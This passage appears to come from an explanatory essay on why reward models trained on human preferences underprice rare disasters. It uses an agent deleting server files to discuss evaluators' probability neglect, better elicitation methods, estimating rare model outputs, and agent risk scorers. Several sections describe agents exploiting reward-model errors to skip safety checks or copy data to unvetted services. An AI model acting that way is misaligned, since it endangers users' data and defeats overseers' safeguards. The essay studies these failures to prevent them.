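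This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid it. The server example is restricted, because the developer already knows that the backup costs 1 unit and only has to infer the loss. If the developer is wrong by a factor of two about the probability the evaluator had in mind, the inferred loss is also wrong by a factor of two. That error would be tolerable, but people's perception of small probabilities can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

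### Why training finds the underpriced risks

A reward model that is right about most commands can still lead an agent to choose bad ones. Training makes the agent favour the commands with the highest predicted reward, and a command can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model has missed something bad about it.

Suppose an agent knows 1,000 ways to tidy a server. In 990 of them, it checks the files first, saves 1 unit of time and has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the database. In the other 10, it skips the checks, saves 2 units and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying it. Evaluators overlook both risks, so the reward model gives each method in the first group a score of 1 and each in the second a score of 2. If destroying the database is as bad as losing 100,000 units of time, the true expected values are 0.9 and −98.

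The reward model is almost exactly right about 99% of the commands. An agent choosing at random would destroy the database about once in 91,000 deletions. An agent that maximises the learned reward always picks one of the ten hasty commands, so it destroys the database once in 1,000 deletions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this as amplification, in which an error that is rare in the original model becomes common after optimisation.

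The usual penalty for moving far from the original behaviour limits this effect but doesn't reverse it. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of each command by exp(reward advantage / penalty strength). The hasty commands start at a 1% share and have a reward advantage of 1 unit. Their share rises to 2.7% if the penalty strength is 1, and to 99.6% if it is 0.1.

Statisticians know a milder form of this problem as the optimiser's curse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as an inequality:

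E[max X] ≥ max E[X]

If each option's score is its true value plus random noise that averages zero, the highest score is on average at least as high as the true value of the best option. Picking the highest score therefore favours options whose scores are too high, such as commands whose risk the reward model underestimates. Overestimating a command's risk does less damage, because the agent avoids that command. As a result, a reward model whose errors average zero can still produce an agent that takes too many risks.

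Good results on test data don't rule this out. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no method could beat random assignment. Using a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, as is usual, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also show that such false gains can arise even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data and the developer uses separate data for choosing and for checking. One cause is that penalties on large estimates pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce. The penalty that shrank a 100,000-unit loss to 7.2 units has this effect on rare harms.

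Missed risks are also more dangerous than random noise, because precautions take time. Among commands that look equally safe to an evaluator, the quickest are often those that skip a check. Rewarding speed while ignoring the risk therefore steadily pushes the agent to remove checks, even if the evaluators' errors were not especially common among hasty commands initially.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall around a bad response if that response starts out more common than the best one and its learned reward is above the current average. An agent that habitually deletes without checking could keep doing so for a long time, even if the reward model correctly ranks checking first.

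When evaluators exaggerate a risk they notice, the agent can end up taking other risks they overlook. Suppose the agent has learned the loss of 7 × 10²³ units from evaluators who inflated a stated probability. It then assigns an expected loss of 7 × 10¹¹ units to a backup with a known failure rate of one in a trillion. It assigns no loss to copying the files to an unfamiliar outside service if no evaluator ever thought of that as risky. The agent would choose the outside service, even if the true chance of losing the data there were 1 in 100.

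## Asking evaluators in ways that make small risks comparable

If evaluators treat a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance alike, a reward model fitted to their choices will score them alike. A developer can try to prevent this by changing the question, for example by setting the small probability beside familiar ones, asking about a million deletions instead of one, or asking for an amount instead of a choice.

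### Why a small number means little by itself

The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee uses "evaluability" to mean how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad when they see it alone. Most people can evaluate a 98% success rate, but few have any sense of whether a 1 in 100,000 risk is high.

In their review of high-stakes decisions, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe a case in which one group valued airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives, while other groups valued equipment that would save some percentage of 150 lives. The groups given percentages above 90% valued the equipment more highly than the group told it would save all 150. The researchers attribute this to the good feeling that a phrase like "98% success rate" evokes. People who saw the options side by side would prefer saving 150 lives to saving 98% of them, or 147.

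In the server example, an evaluator comparing two options sees only one that carries the stated risk. One comparison pairs a backup with a quick deletion that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of data loss, and another pairs the same backup with a deletion that has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. The two probabilities never appear in the same comparison, and different people may judge them.

Putting both risks into one comparison solves only part of the problem. If two deletions are equally fast, almost everyone will choose the one with the smaller risk, so the developer learns the order but not the size of the difference. Sunstein makes the same point about risks of 4 and 7 in 100,000. Most people would prefer the first, but both still seem "small", so they may not care much more about avoiding the second.

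A developer could instead ask each evaluator about a series of risks. *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing* mentions a hypothesis by Tyszka and Zaleskiewicz that people are less sensitive to probability in a single choice than in a series of lotteries with different probabilities. The hypothesis is plausible, but if only the probability changes across the series, evaluators could infer that their answers should change too without having a clear idea of how much.

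### Familiar risks on the same scale

*Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) is the best-known study of how to make tiny probabilities meaningful. The researchers told laypeople the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with other risks such as deaths in car accidents, to find out whether they could judge which plants were safer.

Bare numbers worked badly in the study where average insurance premiums stayed the same across a hundredfold range of tiny risks. Sunstein reports that premiums were also basically the same at 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. The second result is more worrying for a developer, because 1 in 650 is a large risk for a routine action and more than a hundred times the smallest of the three.

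Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman conclude that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. They recommend comparison scenarios at several points along the probability scale, so that people can draw on their own feelings about risk. With several reference points, people can see roughly where a risk lies, rather than only whether it is larger or smaller than one other risk.

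For the server, the break-even risk falls between Ezra Karger's figures for deaths from stings and from lightning. These are poor reference points for a deletion because they cover a whole lifetime, while the agent may delete files many times a day, and because they bring the fear of death into a question about data. Failures from the evaluator's own work would be better reference points, if the developer knew how often they happened. For example, a systems administrator may have a good sense of how often a disk fails in its first month.

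*Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* points out that people may also badly misestimate familiar risks, and recommends using several comparisons partly for this reason. It discusses two risk ladders, charts that list many risks in order of size, but warns that nobody had tested all of their features. It advises pretesting any comparison.

Extra context can also make people more worried without making them better at telling small risks apart. Sunstein cites research in which discussing a low-probability risk raised people's concern even when the discussion was mostly credible reassurance. So if a developer adds reference events and more evaluators choose the backup, that alone doesn't show that the events helped. The developer also needs to check whether evaluators' choices at 1 in 1,000 and at one in a million differ more than they did without the events.

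### Tables, graphs and lists of causes

A graph could supply some of this context at a glance. *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (Heard and Rakow, 2022) tested this with two dangers, lung cancer from smoking and car crashes from speeding. The graphs showed how many times greater the risk became with more years of smoking or higher speed. The graphs for the two dangers plotted the same numbers and differed only in their labels.

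In the first study, 85 psychology students marked on a line how risky each situation was, how safe it was, and how important it was to keep the risk down. They rated cancer as riskier than crashes, which is reasonable if cancer is the worse outcome. But when the risk went up by the same factor, their ratings rose less for cancer than for crashes. The ratings for cancer still rose clearly, so the students hadn't ignored the numbers. This effect is much milder than the one for payments to avoid an electric shock, which stayed nearly flat.

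The second study divided 100 students and staff between a graph, a table and a single written sentence. People who read the sentence showed reduced sensitivity for cancer. The effect was small and not statistically significant for those who saw the graph, and the table fell in between. The difference between the formats was not itself significant, so the study doesn't establish that graphs work better. Heard and Rakow advise caution because, with about 33 people per format, the study had only an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two formats.

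They had somewhat better evidence on a related question, whether people's ratings reflect how fast a risk rises. The risk rose faster for heavy smokers than for light ones, and faster on urban roads than on rural ones. Ratings reflected these differences when people saw a graph or a table, but not when they read one sentence at a time. The table worked as well as the graph, so the benefit probably came from seeing several numbers together rather than from the picture. A developer could add a small table of risks to each comparison with almost no effort.

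These studies used relative risks, such as three times the normal risk, and their participants never had to tell 1 in 1,000 from one in a million. Differences that large are hard to draw to scale. If a bar 10 centimetres tall stands for 1 in 1,000, the bar for one in a million is a tenth of a millimetre tall. A logarithmic scale makes both visible by giving each tenfold increase the same length, but a reader may not see that three steps up the scale means a thousand times the risk. A square metre of paper with a dot every millimetre holds a million dots, so one coloured dot could stand for one in a million and 1,000 coloured dots for 1 in 1,000. This is accurate but impractical to show beside every command.

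Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) used visual aids in a survey that asked people how much they would pay to reduce the risk of death. They wanted the answers to come closer to what economic theory predicts, which is that payments rise nearly in proportion to the size of the risk reduction. Sunstein cites this as one of several imaginative attempts to overcome probability neglect. He is not surprised that, without such help, differences between low probabilities mean little to many people.

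More detail can also make a risk look smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) examines the finding that people judge an outcome less likely when they are told the different ways it can happen and the probability of each. In six experiments, some participants didn't realise what the total probability was, and a small share of very low answers produced at least part of the effect. Helping people understand the figures reduced it. So if a deletion can destroy data in three separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 300,000, the developer should also state the total of about 1 in 100,000. By contrast, a vivid cause given without numbers can make a risk look larger, as terrorism did in the study of flight insurance.

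### Asking about a million deletions

Probabilities are easier to imagine when the question covers many actions. If an agent skips a million backups, it saves ten million minutes, or about 80 years of one person's working time. At a risk of one in a million per skipped backup, it loses one database on average, a loss equal to about eight years of work. At one in a thousand, it loses an average of 1,000 databases. An evaluator who sees no difference between the two probabilities can still see the difference between losing one database and losing 1,000.

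Some evidence suggests that people take a small risk more seriously when it is stated over a longer period. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues report that managers are far more likely to take earthquakes seriously if told that a plant has a 1-in-5 chance of experiencing at least one in its 25-year life than if told the chance is 1 in 100 per year. The two figures roughly agree, since 1 − 0.99^25 is about 22%. Similarly, people are more likely to wear seat belts if told they have a one-third chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving than if told the chance is 0.00001 per trip. Those figures agree if a person makes about 40,500 trips, or a little over two a day.

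People answer very differently when asked about a single trip. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Over 40,500 trips, that adds up to a 1% chance of death.

But these results show that people become more cautious, not that they judge risks more accurately. The seat belt question adds up the danger over 50 years but leaves out the effort. If fastening a belt takes five seconds, doing it on 40,500 trips takes about 56 hours. Most people would still think that worthwhile, but the question should include the total. A developer who tells evaluators that a million deletions without backups will destroy one database, but not that skipping the backups will save 80 years of work, will get too many backups.

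Pooling doesn't work reliably either. When Perfors and Van Dam asked people to choose a policy for 2,000 plays, those who faced two risky options still did not favor the safer one. Participants also had to work out the total risk themselves. Stating the expected number of losses removes that step, but people respond weakly to large numbers of victims, just as they do to probabilities. If bad feelings grew as slowly with the number of losses as the survey about medical research grants suggested, 1,000 lost databases would feel only about five times as bad as one.

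A pooled question also can't reveal a risk the developer doesn't know about, because someone must already have estimated p to write "one database" or "1,000 databases" in the question.

### Reaching the disaster in steps

A developer can find out how bad a disaster is without using tiny probabilities by asking evaluators to compare each harm with a moderate chance of the next worse one. For example, the developer can ask whether they would rather lose 100 minutes of work for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 1,000 minutes. If evaluators split evenly, losing 1,000 minutes is ten times as bad as losing 100.

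Five tenfold steps lead from ten lost minutes to the database. The harms are ten minutes, 100 minutes, about two days of work, a month, ten months, and finally the eight years that the database is worth. Multiplying the ratios gives

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

The chain of ordinary comparisons needed 50,000 steps because each one added 2 units. This chain is short because each step multiplies, but the errors multiply too.

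| Ratio that evaluators give at each step | Inferred loss |
|---|---|
| Always 10 | 100,000 |
| Always 12 | 249,000 |
| Always 8 | 33,000 |
| Typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, independently at each step | Between 40,000 and 250,000 about two-thirds of the time |

Independent errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction compound, so a consistent 20% overestimate at each step becomes a 2.5-fold overestimate by the end. All of these results are still close enough to be useful. An agent that valued the database at 33,000 units would skip the backup at risks up to 1 in 33,000, and its worst mistakes would lose about 2 units per deletion.

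Distorted probabilities cause more error because they bias every step in the same direction. The next table shows the loss a developer would infer from an evaluator who values the database at 100,000 units but weights probabilities by one of the two standard curves, with the same parameters as before.

| Method | Prelec's formula (γ = 0.61) | Tversky and Kahneman's formula (γ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
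| One comparison with a tiny probability | 7 × 10²³ | 18 million |
| Five steps of 10 | 330 million | 7.6 million |
| Ten steps of about 3.2 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

Tenfold steps are still too large. An evaluator who follows Prelec's formula accepts only a 2% chance of the worse harm where an accurate evaluator would accept 10%, so each ratio is about 51 instead of 10. Smaller steps work much better because, under both formulas, evaluators weigh probabilities around one-third almost accurately. Smaller steps also keep the probabilities within the range that experiments have tested, which is why the two formulas agree in the bottom row but differ greatly in the top row.

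Using smaller steps means combining more ratios, which adds random error. If each ratio is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the result is typically wrong by a factor of 3.6 with ten steps, compared with 2.5 with five. But a ratio of about three should be easier to judge than a ratio of ten, so the errors at each step may be smaller.

The developer can check the chain by also asking evaluators to compare the first harm directly with a small chance of the third, which should give the same answer as the two tenfold steps. For an evaluator who follows Prelec's formula, the two steps imply a ratio of about 2,600, while the direct comparison implies about 200,000. A gap that large would let the developer detect the distortion before it reached the reward model.

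Chaining does not correct compressed severity. Suppose the felt badness of a harm grows as its size to the power 0.24, the value that fitted the survey about research grants. Each tenfold increase in size then feels like a 1.74-fold increase, so five of them, a 100,000-fold increase in total, feel like about a 16-fold increase. A direct comparison would give the same answer, as would a chain of smaller steps, so the consistency check would not detect the problem.

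Some harms are also hard to place in a chain. Lost working time can easily be multiplied by ten at each step, but no obvious series of steps leads from a slow clean-up to the loss of a family's photographs. Evaluators who refuse any chance of the next harm would break the chain, though the developer would at least know at which step it broke.

### Amounts instead of choices

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people directly how much better one answer is than another. Their case rests on a theorem that no method can always find the best model from wins and losses alone. In the proof, two models differ on only two requests, and each does better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case but disagree about which request matters more, so they prefer different models. Their evaluators would record exactly the same wins, so any training method would give both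 developers the same model, and one developer would get the wrong one.

On the server, one request might concern a company's only database and the other a folder of temporary files. An agent that always makes backups wins the first comparison and loses the second to an agent that never makes them. Each agent wins once, so counting wins doesn't show which one to use.

The theorem applies to ordinary comparisons between responses to the same request. Choices between lotteries can provide more information, as the chain of harms does, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying them in future work. The theorem also doesn't apply when evaluators compare two policies over a million deletions, because they are then comparing whole models. Comparing whole models is rarely practical, though. Whitfill and Slocum think a person might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer overall.

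Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected more than 25,000 judgments from five labelers, who stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labelers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. To make the amounts comparable across labelers, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary.

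A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained only on which answer won. This is good evidence that the amounts are more than noise. However, the comparison favors the first model, because only that model was trained on the kind of number being predicted. Rewards learned from choices have no natural unit, so some of the second model's error could come from a mismatch of scale.

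Another experiment is more convincing because it tested decisions. Labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three requests, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right in 44 and training on choices in 16, with ties counted as right for both.

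In full-scale training on the labelers' judgments, the model trained on amounts produced the preferred answer hardly more often than the model trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the stated payment, the gap grew to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on choices did better on style. A developer would want the model trained on amounts, because it gets more of the important cases right in exchange for doing somewhat worse on style.

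None of these cases was close to a disaster. Whitfill and Slocum print one example with a high payment, 6.34, where the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error message, and one with a low payment, 0.13. The high payment is about 50 times the low one, while the server example needs a ratio of 100,000. Across the dataset, very large payments were rarer than the Bradley–Terry model would imply.

A budget can limit the ratio further. Whitfill and Slocum describe drawing the payments for all requests from a fixed total. If the total were $100 and a labeler spent nearly all of it on saving the database, the correct payment for saving ten minutes would be a tenth of a cent. A labeler who rounded that up to one cent would value the database at no more than 10,000 times the ten minutes.

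### Grades between a choice and an amount

Many datasets already record whether an answer is "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers have usually turned these grades into numbers by hand. The developers of the language model Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates from the data how large a gap in reward each grade represents. Its models predict an evaluator's grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

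Grades can separate a spelling correction from a correction to dangerous medical advice, which a simple choice can't. But the top grade has no upper limit. In one of the models by Afsharrad and colleagues, the chance that an evaluator gives the top grade is

1/(1 + exp(−(gap − top threshold)))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve shifted by the threshold. If the threshold is 5 units, a gap of 10 units gets the top grade 99.3% of the time, so a gap of 100,000 units can raise that rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that when the model can fit every grade correctly, the estimates can grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty. The estimated size of a disaster would then depend on the penalty again.

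### Payments that barely rise with the risk

A developer might ask evaluators how much they would pay to remove the risk from a deletion, because an amount of money, unlike a rating scale, has no upper limit. If they answered as economic theory predicts, they would pay about 1,000 times as much to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk as to remove a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of the same harm.

Surveys have repeatedly found that the amount people will pay to reduce a risk doesn't rise in proportion to the size of the reduction. In a study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to reduce the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, though the first reduction is three times as large. The same people saw both figures, so the difficulty of judging a number on its own can't be the whole explanation. Sunstein also cites studies of illness from oysters and of pesticide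 residues on fruit and vegetables, in which payments changed little with the risk. In a study of hazardous waste, people offered less for larger reductions.

Someone who offers $100 for the smaller reduction in injury risk and $120 for the larger one implies two different values for the same injury:

$100 / 0.00004 = $2.5 million and $120 / 0.00012 = $1 million

The estimate depends on which reduction the survey happened to use. If payments kept rising by 20% for every threefold increase in risk, a thousandfold increase would raise them only about threefold. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows how little a thousandfold difference might matter.

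People also pay extra to eliminate a risk completely. Sunstein notes that cutting a risk from 0.01 to zero excites people much more than cutting it from 0.04 to 0.03, although both prevent the same number of harms. Evaluators may therefore offer more for a backup if the developer describes it as perfectly safe than if the developer says it cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, even though that cut removes 99.9% of the risk.

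These surveys don't contradict Whitfill and Slocum's results, because their labelers put prices on finished answers and didn't have to consider probabilities. People may be able to say how much worse an error message is than a full answer without being able to say how much worse a risk of 12 in 100,000 is than a risk of 4 in 100,000.

Suppose an evaluator offers the correct 100 units, or about 17 hours of work, to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing the database. If a thousandfold fall in risk reduces the offer only threefold, they will offer about 32 units to remove a one-in-a-million risk, when the correct amount is 0.1 units, or one minute. From the second offer alone, the developer can't tell whether the evaluator values the database at 32 million units or is treating one in a million as about 1 in 3,100.

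## Taking severity from people and probability from measurement

An evaluator's choice between two risky commands depends on both how bad they think each harm would be and how likely they think it is. Decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into parts that people can estimate, separates these two judgments. People say how bad each outcome would be, and the analyst multiplies that by a probability taken from records or calculations.

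In the server example, evaluators would only say that losing the database is as bad as losing 100,000 units. The developer would separately find p, the chance that a deletion destroys the data, and a computer would calculate 1 − 100,000 × p. Because evaluators would never see p, they couldn't round it to zero or inflate it.

### Learning the probability before applying the cost

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the rule for combining the two parts. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a precaution will turn out to be needed. The best policy is to take the precaution whenever that probability is at least

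τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of an unnecessary precaution and c_FN is the cost of omitting a necessary one. An unnecessary backup costs 1 unit. Omitting a necessary one costs 99,999, which is the lost database minus the ten minutes saved. The threshold is therefore 1 in 100,000, the familiar break-even probability. On a server whose data are worth a hundred times as much, it falls to about 1 in 10 million, and nobody has to collect new comparisons or retrain anything.

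The alternative is to build the severity of each error into training, by penalising a missed disaster 99,999 times as heavily as a needless backup. In theory, this leads to the same decisions. But Gans argues that in practice training also penalises complexity, which pulls predictions towards the middle. A risky group of deletions and a safe group can then end up with nearly the same score, and no threshold applied afterwards can separate them.

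Gans proves that, under certain conditions, learning the probability first is at least as good as building in the costs for every decision based on expected utility. One condition is that building in the costs makes extra information less valuable to the learner. Gans warns that developers must check this condition when the weight on an error exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover a weight of 99,999. Gans also says that users who find probabilities hard to handle may do better with a system that has already applied the costs. This exception would matter a great deal if evaluators had to apply the threshold themselves, but software can do it for them.

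### The errors that remain

The table shows the highest risk at which the evaluator would skip a backup, then the highest risk at which an agent would skip it by combining the evaluator's view of severity with the true probability. The correct threshold is always 1 in 100,000.

| Evaluator's error | Evaluator chooses | Agent uses the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
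| Inflates small risks (Prelec's formula) | 1 in 7 × 10²³ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Compresses severity | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| Compresses both severity and probability | 1 in 220 | 1 in 16 |

Taking severity from people and probability from measurement fully corrects the first two evaluators' choices. It doesn't improve the third's, because this person feels the loss of the database as only 16 units, and it makes the fourth's worse, because this person's two errors had partly offset each other. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, an agent using the value of 16 would skip the backup and lose 99 units on average.

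A developer who adopts this method should therefore put most of the effort into estimating severity. Part of the severity of losing a company's records can be measured by adding up the hours needed to rebuild them, so nobody has to judge the total by feel, but there is no such measure for a family's photographs.

### Records, simulations and experts

Accident records can be used to estimate p only if they also count the runs without accidents. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse, but the reports don't include that count. The company that runs an agent can log both. Even a perfect log, though, would have to contain about 300,000 deletions without an accident to show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

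Developers can estimate a rare risk from fewer records by splitting it into more common parts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on a test by how often the tested situation arises in real use. The models' refusal rates looked similar across topics such as self-harm and violent extremism, but the results changed dramatically after this weighting. Suppose an agent on the server destroys data in 1% of tests with a misleading folder name, and such names turn up in 1 job in 10,000. The risk from this cause is one in a million per job, and the developer needs only a few hundred tests and a survey of folder names to estimate it. Adding up the risks from each cause still leaves out any cause that nobody thought to test.

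Simulation can explore causes that have not yet produced an accident. *SafePred* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate a computer, in which a model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. The model also looks for delayed harms, such as a clean-up of log files that makes later audits impossible. It describes risks but doesn't give their probabilities, so a developer who wants a probability has to run a simulation many times. A simulation can't measure a risk much smaller than one divided by the number of runs, a limit that also applies to Tung and colleagues' 50 runs per action.

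Analysts turn to experts when records are missing. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes a model of cancer of the oesophagus that required about a thousand probabilities. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, so patient records were too sparse, and a thorough literature search found almost nothing usable, so the researchers relied on two oncologists. They first asked the oncologists to picture a hundred patients with a given set of characteristics, but this failed because the oncologists had never met that many such patients. Asking them to choose between lotteries also failed, partly because the situations were so rare or unethical that the doctors could hardly imagine them.

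A simpler method worked, in which each question described a patient in ordinary words beside a vertical scale marked with both numbers and phrases such as "improbable". The oncologists answered 150 to 200 questions an hour and said they felt comfortable. But the scale ran from 0 to 100%, with "improbable" at about 15%, and the doctors read that word as 5% or less because oncologists avoid saying "impossible". A risk of 1 in 100,000 would be indistinguishable from zero on such a scale. People's estimates of tiny chances can also depend heavily on how the question is asked, so expert judgment is better for estimating the more common events that make up a risk than the small probability that results from multiplying their chances together.

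### Estimating how often a model does something rare

Part of the risk comes from the agent's randomness. A language model samples its output, so an agent that has handled a request safely a million times can still issue a destructive command the next time. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, a developer who just reruns the request will see such a command once every 10 million runs on average.

Importance sampling is a standard statistical way round this. The developer samples from an altered copy of the model that produces the event far more often, then reduces the weight of each occurrence to undo the alteration:

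estimate = (1/N) × sum of p(y)/q(y)

N is the number of outputs sampled from the copy, the sum covers only the outputs y in which the event happened, and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of y under the original model and the copy. Suppose the event has a 1 in 10 million chance in the original and a 1 in 10 chance in the copy, and every bad output is more likely in the copy by the same factor. A thousand samples then contain about 100 occurrences, each with a weight p(y)/q(y) of one in a million, so the estimate is about 100/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10 million.

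The estimate will usually be too low if the copy makes some routes to the event more common but leaves others rare. If a model can destroy the data in two equally likely ways and the copy makes only one of them common, the estimate will usually be half the true value. If the routes left rare account for 99% of the original risk, it will usually be a hundredth of the true value. This error can't be detected from the sample alone, because the outputs that would show it are missing.

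Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the altered copy by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which aims at much rarer events, reports that Angell and colleagues' method reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs examples of the event, which are hard to obtain when the event is very rare.

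Yang and colleagues instead train the copy in small steps to increase a signal that tends to rise with the event and that they can measure before the event ever occurs. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the training procedure strengthens this penalty when a few outputs begin to dominate the weights. This discourages the copy from settling on a single route to the event. They acknowledge that the copy may have missed some routes even when no small group of outputs dominates the weights.

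To check the results, they used 319 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Most were as simple as a particular token (a word or piece of a word) appearing in a short text, and the rarest had a chance of about one in a billion. For tokens with a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token text, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training the copy takes far more computing than drawing the samples, but the method still used about 950 times less computing overall.

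The method reduced computation much less for more complicated events. When an event required three particular words to appear in any order, the method needed less computation than plain sampling for only one of the five events tested, by a factor of 11. Plain sampling needed less for the other four, which were more common.

An error of a factor of ten or so matters only if it changes the decision. With only 128 samples, Yang and colleagues' estimates for tokens rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of 15, again 95% of the time. If an estimate of 1 in 10 million is too low by that factor, the true risk is about 1 in 670,000, and skipping the backup is still right. But the same error in an estimate of 1 in a million would put the true risk at about 1 in 67,000, which is high enough to make skipping the backup wrong.

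The two models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, are tiny by current standards. The texts were at most 50 tokens long, while an agent's transcript can run to many thousands. Yang and colleagues also held the request fixed, so their estimates leave out the risk from unusual requests. Realistic failures remain hard to test because nobody knows their true probabilities.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind gives only the chance that the agent issues a command. A developer also needs the chance that the command destroys something valuable. Developers can sample from the model to measure how often the agent picks the wrong folder, but they need to survey real servers to learn how often such a folder has no other copy.

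### Systems that score an agent's actions

Several recent systems grade risk by likelihood and severity, but most of them can't represent a rare disaster. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) grades an agent's actions from 0 to 3, and the safest grade covers anything with "almost 0 probability" of a risky outcome. A deletion with a 1 in 1,000 risk and a deletion with a 1 in 1,000,000 risk could both receive that grade. A grade of 1 covers both a likely mild harm and a possible severe one.

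OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades chatbot answers using four levels of harm. Its summary of the levels puts a harm in the lowest level if it is extremely unlikely and in the highest if its worst-case severity is high, so a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe fits both.

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to actually multiplying probability by severity. It lists the possible effects of answering a request, then multiplies weights for the type of action and for each effect's likelihood, severity and immediacy. The weights, fitted to 500 requests labelled harmful or benign, came out near zero for low-likelihood effects and identical for every severity above "minor". A small chance of losing a database would therefore count for almost nothing, and the loss would count no more than any other harm above "minor".

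The system nevertheless sorted harmful requests from harmless ones better than nearly all the systems it was compared with. Its average score was 81 out of 100, against 82 for GPT-4 and 72 for the next best dedicated system. These tests evidently don't require a system to weigh rare disasters correctly, so a good score on them is no evidence that it can.

Narrow severity scales cause the same problem as a 0-to-10 rating. *Recursive Governance* (2026) weights an agent's tools from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. *SciHazard* (2026), which scores answers to dangerous scientific questions, limits severity to whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the mildest harm on a scale with a tenfold range were the ten minutes lost to a backup, losing a database could count as at most 10 times as bad, and an agent would skip the backup whenever the risk of that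 loss was below 1 in 10.

Averaging can also hide a severe risk. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and fairness, and converts the weighted average to a scale from 0 to 100. Its sample thresholds automatically approve anything under 30. With ten equally weighted dimensions, a deletion that scores 1 on one dimension and 0.1 on the other nine gets 19 and is approved automatically. *AURA* also measures how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions and recommends a closer look at actions with a low average and one very high score, but the sample thresholds don't use that measure.

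A single score can still help catch obvious dangers. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a method that can use a language model to score each action from 0 to 1. In one test, the method missed only 3.9% of risky cases but flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. Its scale describes an action's potential impact in words, without giving a probability for that impact.

### Do the scores match people's judgments?

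People's judgments of harm match researchers' labels and models' ratings well when the question is easy. In *SEAM* (2026), two people judged whether carrying out a task would put someone at risk, and 211 of their 212 firm answers agreed with the researchers' labels. *CAPSafe* (2026) had two language models rate hazards for robots from 1 to 10. People asked which of two hazards was worse agreed with the models' ordering in 93% of 30 pairs, though the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which makes the choice easier.

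Looser measures of agreement overstate how well automatic grades match human ones. *AgentBoundary* (2026) found that human and automatic grades for an agent's actions were within one point of each other 96.7% of the time. The scale has only four points, so two people picking grades at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. One point can also separate a likely severe harm from a merely possible one. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental-health conversations, a model agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time about whether an answer was harmful, but agreement beyond chance was only fair (a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

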